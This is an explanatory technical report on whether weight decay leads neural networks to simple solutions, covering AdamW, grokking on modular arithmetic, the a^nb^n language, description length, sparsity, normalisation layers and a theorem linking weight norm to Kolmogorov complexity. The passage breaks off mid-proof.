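# Does weight decay make neural networks find simple solutions to algorithmic tasks?

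## What is weight decay, and why might it be expected to favour simple solutions?

Weight decay is a technique for training neural networks in which every training step shrinks each of the network's weights slightly towards zero. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output for each input. Training changes them to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the outputs fit a set of examples. Under weight decay, a weight keeps its size only if fitting the examples keeps moving it away from zero, and a weight that makes no difference to the fit gradually shrinks towards zero.

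Practitioners use weight decay to train everything from small image classifiers to large language models, because it tends to improve performance on examples outside the training set. The usual explanation is that small weights produce simple functions, and simple functions generalise. Algorithmic tasks allow an unusually clear test of this explanation because their correct outputs follow from an exact rule, so researchers can check whether a network computes that rule or only something close to it. The results so far conflict. Weight decay often leads networks to learn the rule for modular arithmetic, but on formal languages it has pushed networks away from the rule even when they started with it.

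### The penalty and the update rule

Let $\theta$ stand for the list of all weights and $L(\theta)$ for the loss on the training data. The weight norm $\|\theta\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. An L2 penalty adds the squared norm, times a constant, to the data loss:

$$L_{\text{reg}}(\theta) = L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

Plain gradient descent computes the gradient, the direction in which this quantity rises fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far. The gradient of the penalty is simply $\lambda\theta$, so one step is

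$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(\nabla L(\theta_t) + \lambda\theta_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\nabla L(\theta_t).$$

The right-hand side is weight decay, which multiplies every weight by a number just below one and then takes the usual step. The penalty and the decay are therefore equivalent for plain gradient descent. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, point out that even in this case the shrinkage per step is $\eta\lambda$, so changing the learning rate $\eta$ alone also changes the decay.

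The equivalence breaks down under Adam, a widely used optimiser that gives each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average $\hat m$ of a weight's recent gradients and another, $\hat v$, of their squares, and moves the weight by $\eta\,\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Coupled weight decay adds $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient before Adam does its averaging, just as an L2 penalty would, and Adam then divides the decay by $\sqrt{\hat v}$ along with everything else. Decoupled weight decay, which Loshchilov and Hutter introduced under the name AdamW, keeps $\lambda\theta$ out of the averages and subtracts it separately:

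$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\theta_t$$

Suppose two weights are equal in size, but one has typical gradients of 1 and the other has typical gradients of 0.01. If $\lambda\theta$ is much smaller than both gradients, coupled decay pulls the first weight towards zero a hundred times more weakly than the second. Decoupled decay shrinks both weights by the same fraction.

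Under Adam, no choice of constants makes an L2 penalty equivalent to decoupled weight decay. Loshchilov and Hutter write the optimiser's rescaling as a matrix $M$. At each step, decoupled decay removes $\eta\lambda\theta$ and an L2 penalty with constant $\lambda'$ removes $\eta\lambda' M\theta$. These agree for every $\theta$ only if $M$ rescales all weights alike, which it does not under Adam. The same paper also shows that if the rescaling stayed fixed during training, decoupled decay would minimise a loss with the penalty $\sum_i s_i\theta_i^2$ instead of $\sum_i \theta_i^2$, where $s_i$ is large for weights with a history of large gradients. Adam changes its rescaling at every step, so this result is only a guide to intuition. AdamW does not descend any one fixed penalised loss, and the phrase "the minimum of the regularised loss" is therefore loose when an experiment used AdamW. In Loshchilov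 and Hutter's image-classification experiments, Adam gained nothing from an L2 penalty, while AdamW cut the test error by about 15% relative to Adam with the penalty.

### Two running tasks

To add modulo a number $p$, add as usual and keep the remainder after division by $p$. With $p = 5$, for example, $3 + 4 = 2$. The whole task fits in a table, and a learner who sees some of the cells has to fill in the others:

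| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | ? | 0 |
| **2** | ? | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 |
| **4** | 4 | ? | 1 | 2 | ? |

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used the prime $p = 97$, which gives 9,409 cells for addition. They trained a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) on a random share of the cells, the training fraction, and held out the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input did not show that 13 is closer to 14 than to 80. It had about 400,000 weights, far more than there are cells, and could easily memorise the training answers. A memorising solution fails on the held-out cells, which a generalising solution fills in correctly. Because the table is finite, we can check every cell, and a network that gets all 9,409 right is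 an exact solution.

The other task has no such end. The language $a^nb^n$ consists of all strings in which some number of $a$'s precedes the same number of $b$'s: $ab$, $aabb$, $aaabbb$ and so on. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) studied a version in which a network reads a string symbol by symbol and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. The value of $n$ follows a geometric distribution with parameter 0.3. While the network is reading $a$'s, the right prediction is always 70% for another $a$ and 30% for a $b$. After the first $b$, exactly $n-1$ more $b$'s follow before the string ends, so the network has to count to predict the end correctly.

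Under this distribution, only about one string in 1,250 has $n$ above 20. The test therefore covers every $n$ from 1 to 1,000 beyond the longest training example. If training stops at $n = 20$, the test runs to 1,020. A network that counts correctly only up to 20 has learned something useful, but it does not solve the task exactly. Because the language is infinite, even a perfect test score cannot fully prove that a network is exact. For this reason, Abudy and colleagues start from golden networks, which solve the task exactly and whose output probabilities match those of the grammar.

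The two sets of experiments also apply different kinds of decay. Power and colleagues mostly used AdamW with a decay of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. If the learning rate multiplies the decay, as in the formula above, each step shrinks every weight by a thousandth, and a weight that gets no gradient from the data falls to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as the typical decay for language models. In their gradient-descent runs, Abudy and colleagues used the coupled form, adding an L2 penalty to the loss and training with Adam.

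### Grokking

Grokking is generalisation that occurs long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues discovered and named it while training networks on tables like the one above. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered nearly all the training cells correctly within 1,000 steps. On the held-out cells, it showed very little sign of generalising for the first 100,000 steps, then reached near-perfect accuracy by about a million. Generalisation took much longer when the network trained on a smaller fraction of the table. For one operation, near a fraction of 25–30%, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50%. *Omnigrok* (2022) later reported weaker forms of the effect on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, in a slightly non-standard setup.

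The million-step run used Adam with no weight decay, to show how late generalisation can begin. The evidence for weight decay came from a separate comparison on the product of permutations of five objects, where it more than halved the data the network needed compared with most other interventions, including dropout, added noise and different learning rates. So from the start, weight decay looked like a strong aid to generalisation but not a requirement for it.

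### Why small weights might mean a simple solution

The oldest argument concerns linear networks, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that weight decay in these networks selects the smallest weight vector that solves the problem, and that a well-chosen amount of it also suppresses some of the noise in the training targets. For example, suppose a network has two weights and one training example, with both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2. Every pair with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fits, including $(101, -99)$. The data constrain only the sum, so the difference $w_1 - w_2$ receives no gradient from them, and decay shrinks it at every step until it is almost zero and the weights are close to $(1, 1)$. Weight decay therefore removes what isn't needed to fit the data, which is a reasonable meaning of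 "simple". However, the smallest solution need not have the fewest non-zero weights. The pair $(2, 0)$ has only one, but its norm is larger than that of $(1, 1)$.

For networks with non-linear units, textbooks tend to explain the effect of weight decay in terms of smoothness. Large weights make a unit's output jump when its input changes slightly (Reed and Marks, 1999, *Neural Smithing*), so a preference for small weights is a preference for smooth functions. This preference is sensible for photographs or sensor readings, but much less so for this report's example tasks. A slight change in the input means little when the inputs are arbitrary symbols, and a counter has to react sharply to the difference between 500 and 501.

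A further argument reads the penalty as a prior belief. Suppose that before seeing any data one expects each weight to come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The negative logarithm of that prior is

$$-\log p(\theta) = \frac{\|\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}.$$

If the weights have a Gaussian prior centred on zero, then by Bayes' rule the most probable weights given the data minimise the usual data loss (the negative log-likelihood) plus an L2 penalty, which is stronger for a narrower prior. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, notes that this interpretation does not hold for decoupled weight decay, because AdamW does not minimise that sum. Even where the interpretation holds, a prior favouring near-zero weights may explain only part of weight decay's benefit. Power and colleagues drew this conclusion after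 finding that decaying the weights towards their random starting values, instead of towards zero, also helped, though less than ordinary weight decay.

Statistical learning theory offers something closer to a guarantee. Classical bounds on a network's error on new examples grow with the number of weights, which makes them useless for a network with more weights than examples. In 1996 Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proved a bound in which the number of weights does not appear. Consider a classifier with $\ell$ layers of sigmoid units, whose outputs are smooth and bounded, and let the absolute values of the weights into each unit sum to at most $A$. With $m$ training examples and $n$ inputs, the probability of misclassifying a new example exceeds an estimate computed from the training set by at most a term of order

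$$(cA)^{\ell(\ell+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{m}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, with $c$ a constant. Bartlett took this as support for weight decay. The dependence on $A$ is steep: with two layers, doubling $A$ multiplies the term by eight, and it takes 64 times as many examples to make up for that. The bound also concerns the sum of absolute values at each unit, whereas weight decay controls the sum of squares over the whole network.

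A deeper limitation for exact rules is that a bound of this type covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data. In $a^nb^n$, a network could fail on every string with $n$ above 20 and still be wrong on fewer than one string in a thousand. Small weights could therefore guarantee a low error rate without guaranteeing that the network can count.

### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

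Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the facts, underlies all these arguments. Applying it requires a measure of simplicity. The weight norm is one candidate, and another is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down under a fixed code.

The minimum description length principle (MDL) turns this into a rule for choosing models. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, explained it with a sender and a receiver. Both know the inputs, but only the sender knows the correct outputs. The sender transmits a network and then whatever corrections the receiver needs to turn its predictions into the correct outputs. The best model makes the whole message shortest. In symbols, one minimises

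$$|H| + |D:H|,$$

where $|H|$ is the length of the description of the model and $|D:H|$ the length of the data given the model.

Modular addition illustrates which models MDL favours. One answer modulo 97 takes about 6.6 bits, so the answers for half the table take about 31,000 bits. Without a model, all of them must be sent as corrections. A lookup table needs no corrections, but describing it takes the same 31,000 bits, so it saves nothing. The eight-character expression `(a+b)%97` replaces the table with 64 bits, plus a fixed number of bits to specify the programming language. In $a^nb^n$ the data term never reaches zero, because the length of each string is random. Abudy and colleagues report 139 bits for their golden network and about 1,532 bits for the training strings given that network. A larger network can reduce the second number by fitting accidents of the sample, such as a length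 that came up too often by chance, but MDL also counts the extra bits needed to describe the larger network.

Weight decay is itself a rough form of MDL. A Gaussian code fixed in advance gives short codewords to weights near zero, and it makes the network's description length proportional to the sum of its squared weights, up to a constant. Hinton and van Camp derived the standard weight-decay objective in this way and regarded its success as a vindication of what they called a "crude MDL approach". Weigend, Rumelhart and Huberman (1990) had already designed a related penalty, inspired by MDL, in *Generalization by Weight-Elimination with Application to Forecasting*. Hinton and van Camp also noted that the code uses the same fine precision for every weight, including those that a few bits would describe well enough. Abudy and colleagues make the converse objection that a numerically small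 weight can carry a great deal of information in its later digits.

The Kolmogorov complexity $K(f)$ of a function $f$ is the length of the shortest program that computes it in some fixed universal programming language, so it does not depend on any particular code for networks. Addition modulo 97 has low complexity, while a random table of the same size almost certainly has high complexity, however either is implemented. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff built a theory of prediction on this idea, in which each extra bit of program length halves a hypothesis's prior probability. This formalizes Occam's razor, but no algorithm can compute $K$ in general, and its value depends somewhat on the choice of language.

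### Three claims that the debate runs together

"Weight decay favours simple solutions" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

1. *The global-minimum claim.* Of all possible settings of the weights, the one with the lowest regularised loss computes the simplest solution.
2. *The local-minimum claim.* The simplest solution sits at the bottom of some valley of the regularised loss, so that small changes to the weights only make things worse. A deeper valley may exist elsewhere.
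3. *The reachability claim.* Training from an ordinary random start, with an ordinary optimiser and a finite number of steps, arrives at the simplest solution.

The claim that the global minimum of the regularised loss is the simplest solution has substance only if simplicity is defined independently of weight norm, for example by description length or Kolmogorov complexity. If "simplest" just means "smallest weight norm", the claim is nearly empty, because among solutions that fit the data equally well, the one with the smallest norm has the lowest regularised loss by definition. Musat proves a result linking weight norm to an independent notion of simplicity for one class of networks, and states that it covers global optima but not the dynamics of training.

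The local-minimum claim is weaker, and one can test it directly by starting the network at an exact solution, training it, and checking whether it stays there, as Abudy and colleagues do with their golden networks. They argue that a suitable objective should make a perfect solution at least a local minimum, so that training leaves it only for something equally good or better. But where the data loss is flat, the penalty still contributes a gradient of $\lambda\theta$, which vanishes only when every weight is zero. A network that already fits the data as well as possible will therefore always drift a little under weight decay, until the gradient of the data loss balances that of the penalty. This drift can be harmless in modular addition, where only the highest-scoring answer counts, but even a small drift can spoil an exact match in $a^nb^n$, where the whole probability distribution has to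 be correct. The test should therefore be whether the network settles near the exact solution with its rule intact.

Whether an optimiser reaches a solution is a separate question from whether the objective favours it. An optimiser can stop at a good solution that the objective does not favour because it has not finished minimising. Abudy and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the successes of gradient descent, but they object that partly minimising the wrong objective does not make it the right one. This objection may not matter to a practitioner who only wants a working network. Conversely, the objective can favour a good solution that the optimiser has not yet reached. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) built a toy model in which the regularised loss favours the generalising solution throughout, yet the memorising one dominates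 early in training because it is faster to learn.

An experiment that starts from random weights and fails is therefore hard to interpret. Power and colleagues found that their networks never generalised on $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table, although the rule is barely longer than the one for addition. The accuracy curves are consistent with two explanations. Perhaps the regularised loss has its minimum at the rule and training did not reach it in time, or perhaps a network needs such large weights to compute this polynomial that memorising the table gives a lower regularised loss.

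## Can a network with small weights still be complex?

A network with small weights can still be complex, because the size of a weight does not determine how much information it holds. The weight norm also depends on how a network implements its function, so two networks can compute the same function with very different norms. Because of this freedom, weight decay leads to sparse solutions in some architectures but has almost no direct influence on the function in others.

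### Information in small weights

Abudy and colleagues compare the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. The L2 penalty squares each weight, so the penalty on the second is about 20 times smaller. As fractions, though, the first is 1/10 and the second is 1117/50,000. Abudy and colleagues measure description length with a code that uses fewer bits when the numerator and denominator have fewer digits, so the second weight has the longer description. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) spell out an example bit by bit in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*. One bit gives the sign, and the numerator and denominator follow. To show where each integer ends, the code starts with a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The number 5 is 101 in binary and becomes 1110101. An integer with $k$ binary digits takes $2k+1$ bits.

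| Weight | Fraction | Sign | Numerator | Denominator | Total bits | Squared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50,000 | 1 | 23 | 33 | 57 | 0.0005 |

A network may not use all the information in a long code. If it works just as well with a weight of 1/45 (about 0.0222) instead of 0.02234, then 17 bits are enough for that weight. Gradient descent leaves nearly every weight with a long string of digits, many of them probably useless. Lan and colleagues therefore round each weight to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000 before measuring a trained network. This turns 0.02234 into 21/940, which takes 33 bits.

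The extra digits do harm when they encode chance variation in the training sample. In $a^nb^n$, the correct probability of another $a$ is 0.7. Suppose a single weight holds this probability directly, and the actual frequency in a sample of 500 strings is 0.687. The value 0.687 is wrong, but it fits the sample better than 0.7 and is smaller, so it gives both a lower data loss and a lower L2 penalty. Under the fraction code, 7/10 takes 17 bits and 687/1000 takes 43. The better fit saves only about one bit in total over the sample's roughly 1,600 predictions of this kind, so MDL keeps 7/10.

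In principle a small number can hold any amount of information. Siegelmann and Sontag used this in 1992 to show that recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time, can simulate any Turing machine. Their construction keeps a whole stack in one number. A stack is a list in which one can add, remove or read items only at the top. Let $s_1$ be the top item, $s_2$ the one below it and so on, each either 0 or 1. The stack becomes

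$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2s_i+1}{4^i},$$

which is a number between 0 and 1 whose base-4 digits are all 1 or 3. *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, a 2020 paper, gives the arithmetic for each operation. Adding an item $s$ replaces $v$ with $v/4 + s/2 + 1/4$, removing it again gives $4v - 2s - 1$, and the top item is $4v-2$, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.

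For example, the stack 1, 0, 1 is $3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64$, or about 0.86. Adding a 0 on top changes the value to 119/256, or about 0.46, so the number is smaller even though the stack has more items. A stack of 1,000 items still has a value below 1. Used as a weight, that value would add less than 1 to the squared norm, but the fraction code would need about 8,000 bits for it. Abudy and colleagues note that a network could in principle store an entire training corpus in a single weight this way, so a network with few non-zero weights isn't necessarily simple either.

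The stack example shows that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. Lan and colleagues point out that Siegelmann and Sontag store the number in a unit's activation, the value it computes while running, rather than in a weight. They also concede that standard gradient methods would most probably not reach such specific weights, though a better search algorithm might. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) notes that the construction also needs unlimited precision and running time. An ordinary 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, enough for a stack of 12 items. Musat rules out the problem by assuming weights of fixed precision, which can each hold only a limited number of bits. In ordinary training, the more realistic danger is that the network fits accidents of the sample.

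### One function, many norms

A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, a network with one input $x$ and output $v\cdot\text{ReLU}(wx)$ computes the same function with $w = v = 1$ as with $w = 10$ and $v = 0.1$, but the squared norm of its weights is 2 in the first case and 100.01 in the second. Rescaling also changes the length of the fraction code. A weight of 1/10 takes 13 bits, but multiplying it by 7/9 gives 7/90, which takes 23.

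A fairer comparison takes the smallest norm among all the rescaled versions of a network. *Path-SGD* (2015) does this for a related measure, based on the weights into each unit, and shows that a single forward pass through the network is enough to compute the minimum. Weight decay makes a similar choice during training, since it shrinks large weights by a greater amount than small ones. Because $(|w|-|v|)^2$ cannot be negative,

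$$w^2 + v^2 \ge 2|wv|,$$

with equality when $w$ and $v$ have the same size. For a fixed product, the smallest possible L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w^2+v^2)$ is therefore $\lambda|wv|$. This is an L1 penalty, one proportional to absolute size, on the product. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks in the Feature Learning Regime* (2025) uses this inequality to show that a linear regression with every coefficient written as such a product is exactly the lasso, the standard method for finding sparse linear models.

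An L1 penalty can make a coefficient exactly zero, but an L2 penalty on the coefficient itself only shrinks it. Suppose the data loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta-c)^2$, so the data favour $\theta = c$, and let $\lambda = 0.1$. If $\theta$ is a single weight, the L2 penalty turns targets of 1 and 0.05 into 0.91 and 0.045. If $\theta$ is a product of two weights, the L2 penalty on those weights acts as an L1 penalty $\lambda|\theta|$, and the same targets become 0.9 and 0. The smaller coefficient becomes exactly zero because the slope of $\lambda|\theta|$ does not decrease as $\theta$ approaches zero.

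More factors strengthen the preference for sparsity. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, replaced every weight in a network with a product of $D$ factors and put the L2 penalty on the factors. They proved that the resulting problem has the same global and local minima as the original network with the penalty $\lambda\sum_i|w_i|^{2/D}$. The problem from the linear-network argument, in which two weights must sum to 2, shows what changes with $D$:

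| Factors per weight | Penalty per weight, before multiplying by $\lambda$ | Total for (1, 1) | Total for (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w^2$ | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | $\lvert w\rvert$ | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | $\lvert w\rvert^{2/3}$ | 2 | 1.59 |
| 4 | $\lvert w\rvert^{1/2}$ | 2 | 1.41 |

With one factor, weight decay penalises (1, 1) less than the sparse solution. With two it penalises them equally, and with three or more it penalises the sparse solution less. As $D$ grows, the penalty approaches a count of the non-zero weights. But training doesn't always reach the sparse minimum. In one of Kolb and colleagues' experiments with four factors, a network trained at a low learning rate generalised as well as one trained at a high learning rate. The high learning rate set 99.4% of the weights to zero, while the low one didn't make the network sparse at all.

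In ordinary networks, consecutive layers have an effect similar to writing each weight as a product. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, explain that if the L2 penalty leaves out the biases, every ReLU unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norms at a minimum of the regularised loss. For a network with one hidden layer, the penalty then amounts to the sum over units of the product of these two norms, which favours switching whole units off. The argument requires that multiplying a unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, as it does for a ReLU. The LSTM that Lan and colleagues study, a recurrent network, lacks this property in its sigmoid and tanh units.

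Low rank is the counterpart of sparsity for layers that multiply matrices with no non-linear unit between them. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches along each of them. *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation of Large Models* (2025) describes how an L2 penalty on $L$ matrices becomes, up to a constant, a penalty on the sum of the singular values of their product, each raised to the power $2/L$. With two matrices, this is an L1 penalty on the singular values. With more matrices, it comes closer to counting the non-zero singular values.

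Most results of this kind concern networks that have the smallest possible norm among those that fit the data, as *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) points out. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2022) instead analyses training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, and does not assume that training converges. It predicts lower rank with smaller batches, higher learning rates or stronger decay, and finds that the effect requires weight decay. AdamW is harder to analyse, but the preference for sparsity may partly remain. If AdamW's rescaling of the gradients stayed fixed, the penalty on two factors would be $s_1w^2 + s_2v^2$, and its smallest value for a given product $wv$ would be $2\sqrt{s_1s_2}\,|wv|$. This is still an L1 penalty on the product, but its strength depends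 on the gradient history.

These results are the best argument for treating weight decay as a simplicity penalty, because sparsity and rank are defined without reference to the norm. A preference for sparsity also has a practical benefit when the true rule is sparse. *Continual Classification Beyond the Kernel Regime* (2026) restates the known result that the number of examples needed can then grow with only the logarithm of the number of inputs under an L1 penalty, but generally grows in proportion to the number of inputs under an L2 penalty. The same paper notes that the derivation fails if the penalty pulls weights towards earlier values instead of zero, so the derivation can't explain why Power and colleagues also saw a benefit from decay towards the starting weights.

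A sparse network does not necessarily compute a short program. A network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units computes a function whose graph is made of straight pieces. Parhi and Nowak show that the weight decay penalty for such a network measures the total change in slope. Consider the function $x \bmod 10$ on the whole numbers from 0 to 1,000. Its program is a few characters long, but its graph drops from 9 to 0 a hundred times, so the network needs about 200 bends, with a total change in slope of about 2,000. Making the range ten times longer makes the penalty ten times larger, although the program stays the same.

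Even the preference for few bends depends on whether the penalty includes biases. If it ignores them, one bend that changes the slope by 1 adds as much to the penalty as ten bends that each change it by 0.1. Boursier and Flammarion (2023) proved in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* that including biases multiplies the amount a bend at position $x$ adds by $\sqrt{1+x^2}$. This weighting makes the smallest-norm fit unique and sparse.

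### Weight decay before a normalisation layer

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard spread. Batch normalisation takes a unit's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the values for three examples are 1, 2 and 3, they become -1.22, 0 and 1.22. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 changes the values to 10, 20 and 30, but the normalised values stay the same. The overall scale of those weights therefore has no effect on what the network computes.

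van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that an L2 penalty on such weights does not make the function simpler. Shrinking them always lowers the penalty and never raises the data loss, so the regularised loss keeps falling as they approach zero and has no minimum. A memorising solution and a generalising one can both have arbitrarily small weights in these layers, and the penalty on them gives no reason to prefer either.

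Weight decay still changes training, because the size of the weights determines how far each step turns them. If the weights are ten times larger, the gradient is ten times smaller, and a step of any given length turns the weight vector by about a tenth of the angle, so the turn is about a hundred times smaller. The effective learning rate under plain gradient descent is therefore $\eta/\|w\|^2$, and weight decay raises it by shrinking $w$.

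The gradient is always at right angles to $w$, since changing the length of $w$ leaves the loss unchanged. By Pythagoras, each gradient step therefore lengthens $w$, while decay shortens it. Write $r$ for the norm of $w$ and $G$ for the size the gradient would have if $r$ were 1. Then

$$r_{t+1}^2 = (1-\eta\lambda)^2 r_t^2 + \frac{\eta^2G^2}{r_t^2}.$$

If the two effects balance and $\eta\lambda$ is small, then $r^2 \approx G\sqrt{\eta/(2\lambda)}$, and the effective learning rate is about $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}/G$. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore changes the effective learning rate as much as doubling $\eta$ does. Van Laarhoven's paper gives $\sqrt{\eta/\lambda}$ instead, which does not follow from its own formula for the norm. Later theory, reviewed in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025), uses the product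 $\eta\lambda$.

Van Laarhoven tested the explanation on small image classifiers by resetting the weights to norm 1 after every step. The strength of the penalty then barely affected the test error, except at very high values. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that without weight decay, the effective learning rate in a batch-normalised network fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 epochs (passes through the data). With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant between planned changes to the learning rate. The paper attributes nearly all of weight decay's effect on generalisation in these networks to this difference.

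Recent work suggests that the balance is not always stable. *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (Amin, Chang and Khanna, 2026) derives an exact formula for how the effective step changes under SGD. With a constant learning rate, decay increases the effective step at every iteration, and growth in the norm reduces it. In a simplified model the paper solves exactly, the balance point is unstable, so the effective step oscillates instead of settling. The paper also finds that growth in the norm reduces the effective step less strongly under Adam than under SGD.

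Normalisation also makes a network's total weight norm a poor guide to what weight decay has done. In experiments in *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026), weight decay shrank the output layer, whose scale affected the network's function, much less than the layers whose scale did not. A large fall in the total norm can therefore come mostly from weights whose size does not affect the function.

In language-model training, shrinking the weights further is not always useful. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, Apte (2026) reduced the decay as the learning rate fell, so that the weight norm levelled off instead of shrinking throughout training. The largest model, with about 930 million weights, reached the same validation loss in 30% fewer steps. Apte argues that overfitting is unlikely when training examples far outnumber weights, and that weight decay helps mainly by keeping training stable.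 This argument does not apply to Power and colleagues' modular addition, where the weights far outnumber the table cells.

Weight decay can still affect the function directly in a network with normalisation layers. Each of these layers usually multiplies its output by an adjustable scale, and van Laarhoven notes that decay on the last such scale constrains the function. Layer normalisation, the usual kind in transformers, standardises across all the units in a layer for one example at a time. It cancels a change of scale only if all of the layer's weights change by the same factor, so the relative sizes of weights into different units still matter. Many layers in a transformer also add their outputs to a running sum before normalisation, so rescaling one layer alone changes its share of that sum.

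## When does the smallest weight norm provably mean the shortest program?

Musat proved in 2026 that the smallest weight norm corresponds to the shortest program in one family of networks, transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly and whose weights can take only a fixed set of values. This is the strongest theoretical result in favour of treating weight decay as a simplicity penalty. The correspondence is exact only in the limit of very complex functions. The proof also concerns the best possible network, so it supports the global-minimum claim but doesn't show whether training can reach that network.

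### The theorem

A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly and feeds the output of each pass into the next. In Musat's version, the network starts from an input string and works on a row of positions called its context. Each pass adds an empty position to the context, which gives the network unlimited working memory. It can emit one output symbol per pass until it halts. The theorem is

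$$\min_{\theta:\,F_\theta=f}\;\sum_i\left|\frac{\theta_i}{\delta}\right|^p\;\sim\;\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}.$$

- $f$ is a function from strings to strings that some program computes, halting on every input.
- $K(f)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest such program.
- $F_\theta$ is the function that a network with weights $\theta$ computes. The minimum covers networks of every size.
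- $\delta$ is the precision. Every weight is a whole multiple of $\delta$, up to a fixed maximum size.
- The exponent $p$ is fixed and at least 1. The sum equals $\|\theta\|_p^p/\delta^p$, where $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of $|\theta_i|^p$ over all weights, or the squared weight norm if $p=2$.
- The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as $K(f)$ grows without limit.

Dividing by $\delta$ measures every weight in units of the smallest possible one. If $\delta = 0.1$ and $p = 2$, a weight of 0.1 counts as 1 and a weight of 0.3 counts as 9. Since $x/\log_2 x$ grows with $x$, a function whose shortest program is much longer also needs a larger norm. If the shortest programs for two functions are nearly equal in length, the theorem does not determine which function has the smaller norm.

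The proof appears in a preprint. Musat reports using language models extensively to construct proofs and to help write the appendices, which contain the detailed constructions. He says he checked the models' output.

### From a network to a short program

One half of the proof shows that a network with a small norm has a short description. Let $N = \|\theta\|_p^p/\delta^p$. Every non-zero weight adds at least 1 to $N$, so the network has at most $N$ non-zero weights. Musat first removes every unit whose incoming weights are all zero, since such a unit never affects the output. The remaining matrices have at most about $N$ rows and $N$ columns.

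The program then lists the non-zero weights. For each matrix it records how many of them each row contains, which takes a number of bits proportional to $N$. Each non-zero weight needs a further $\log_2 N$ bits for its column, and the values together take another number of bits proportional to $N$. A fixed piece of code rebuilds the network from this list and runs it. The whole program has length

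$$N\log_2 N + O(N),$$

where $O(N)$ is a term that grows at most in proportion to $N$. No program for $f$ is shorter than $K(f)$, so $N$ cannot fall much below $K(f)/\log_2 K(f)$.

### From a program to a small network

The other half has to store a program of $n$ bits using only about $n/\log_2 n$ of the smallest weights. Each weight's value holds only a fixed number of bits, so Musat stores the program in the positions of the non-zero weights. A single non-zero entry in a 16-by-16 matrix can be in any of 256 places, so its position can represent 8 bits. In a larger matrix, each position represents more bits.

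Musat uses a square matrix $W$ with $b$ rows, in which $k$ entries equal $\delta$ and the rest are zero. He chooses

$$b \approx \frac{n}{(\log_2 n)^2},\qquad k \approx \frac{n}{\log_2(b^2/n)}.$$

There are at least $(b^2/k)^k \ge 2^n$ matrices of this kind, so each $n$-bit program can be assigned a different one. As $n$ grows, the ratio of $k$ to $n/\log_2 n$ approaches 1.

The network now has to read its own weights. It keeps two pointers, $r$ for the current row and $c$ for the current column. Each is a list of $b$ units of which exactly one equals 1 and the others 0. On every pass the network computes

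$$z = \sum_i \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_j W_{ij}c_j + \delta r_i - \delta\Big).$$

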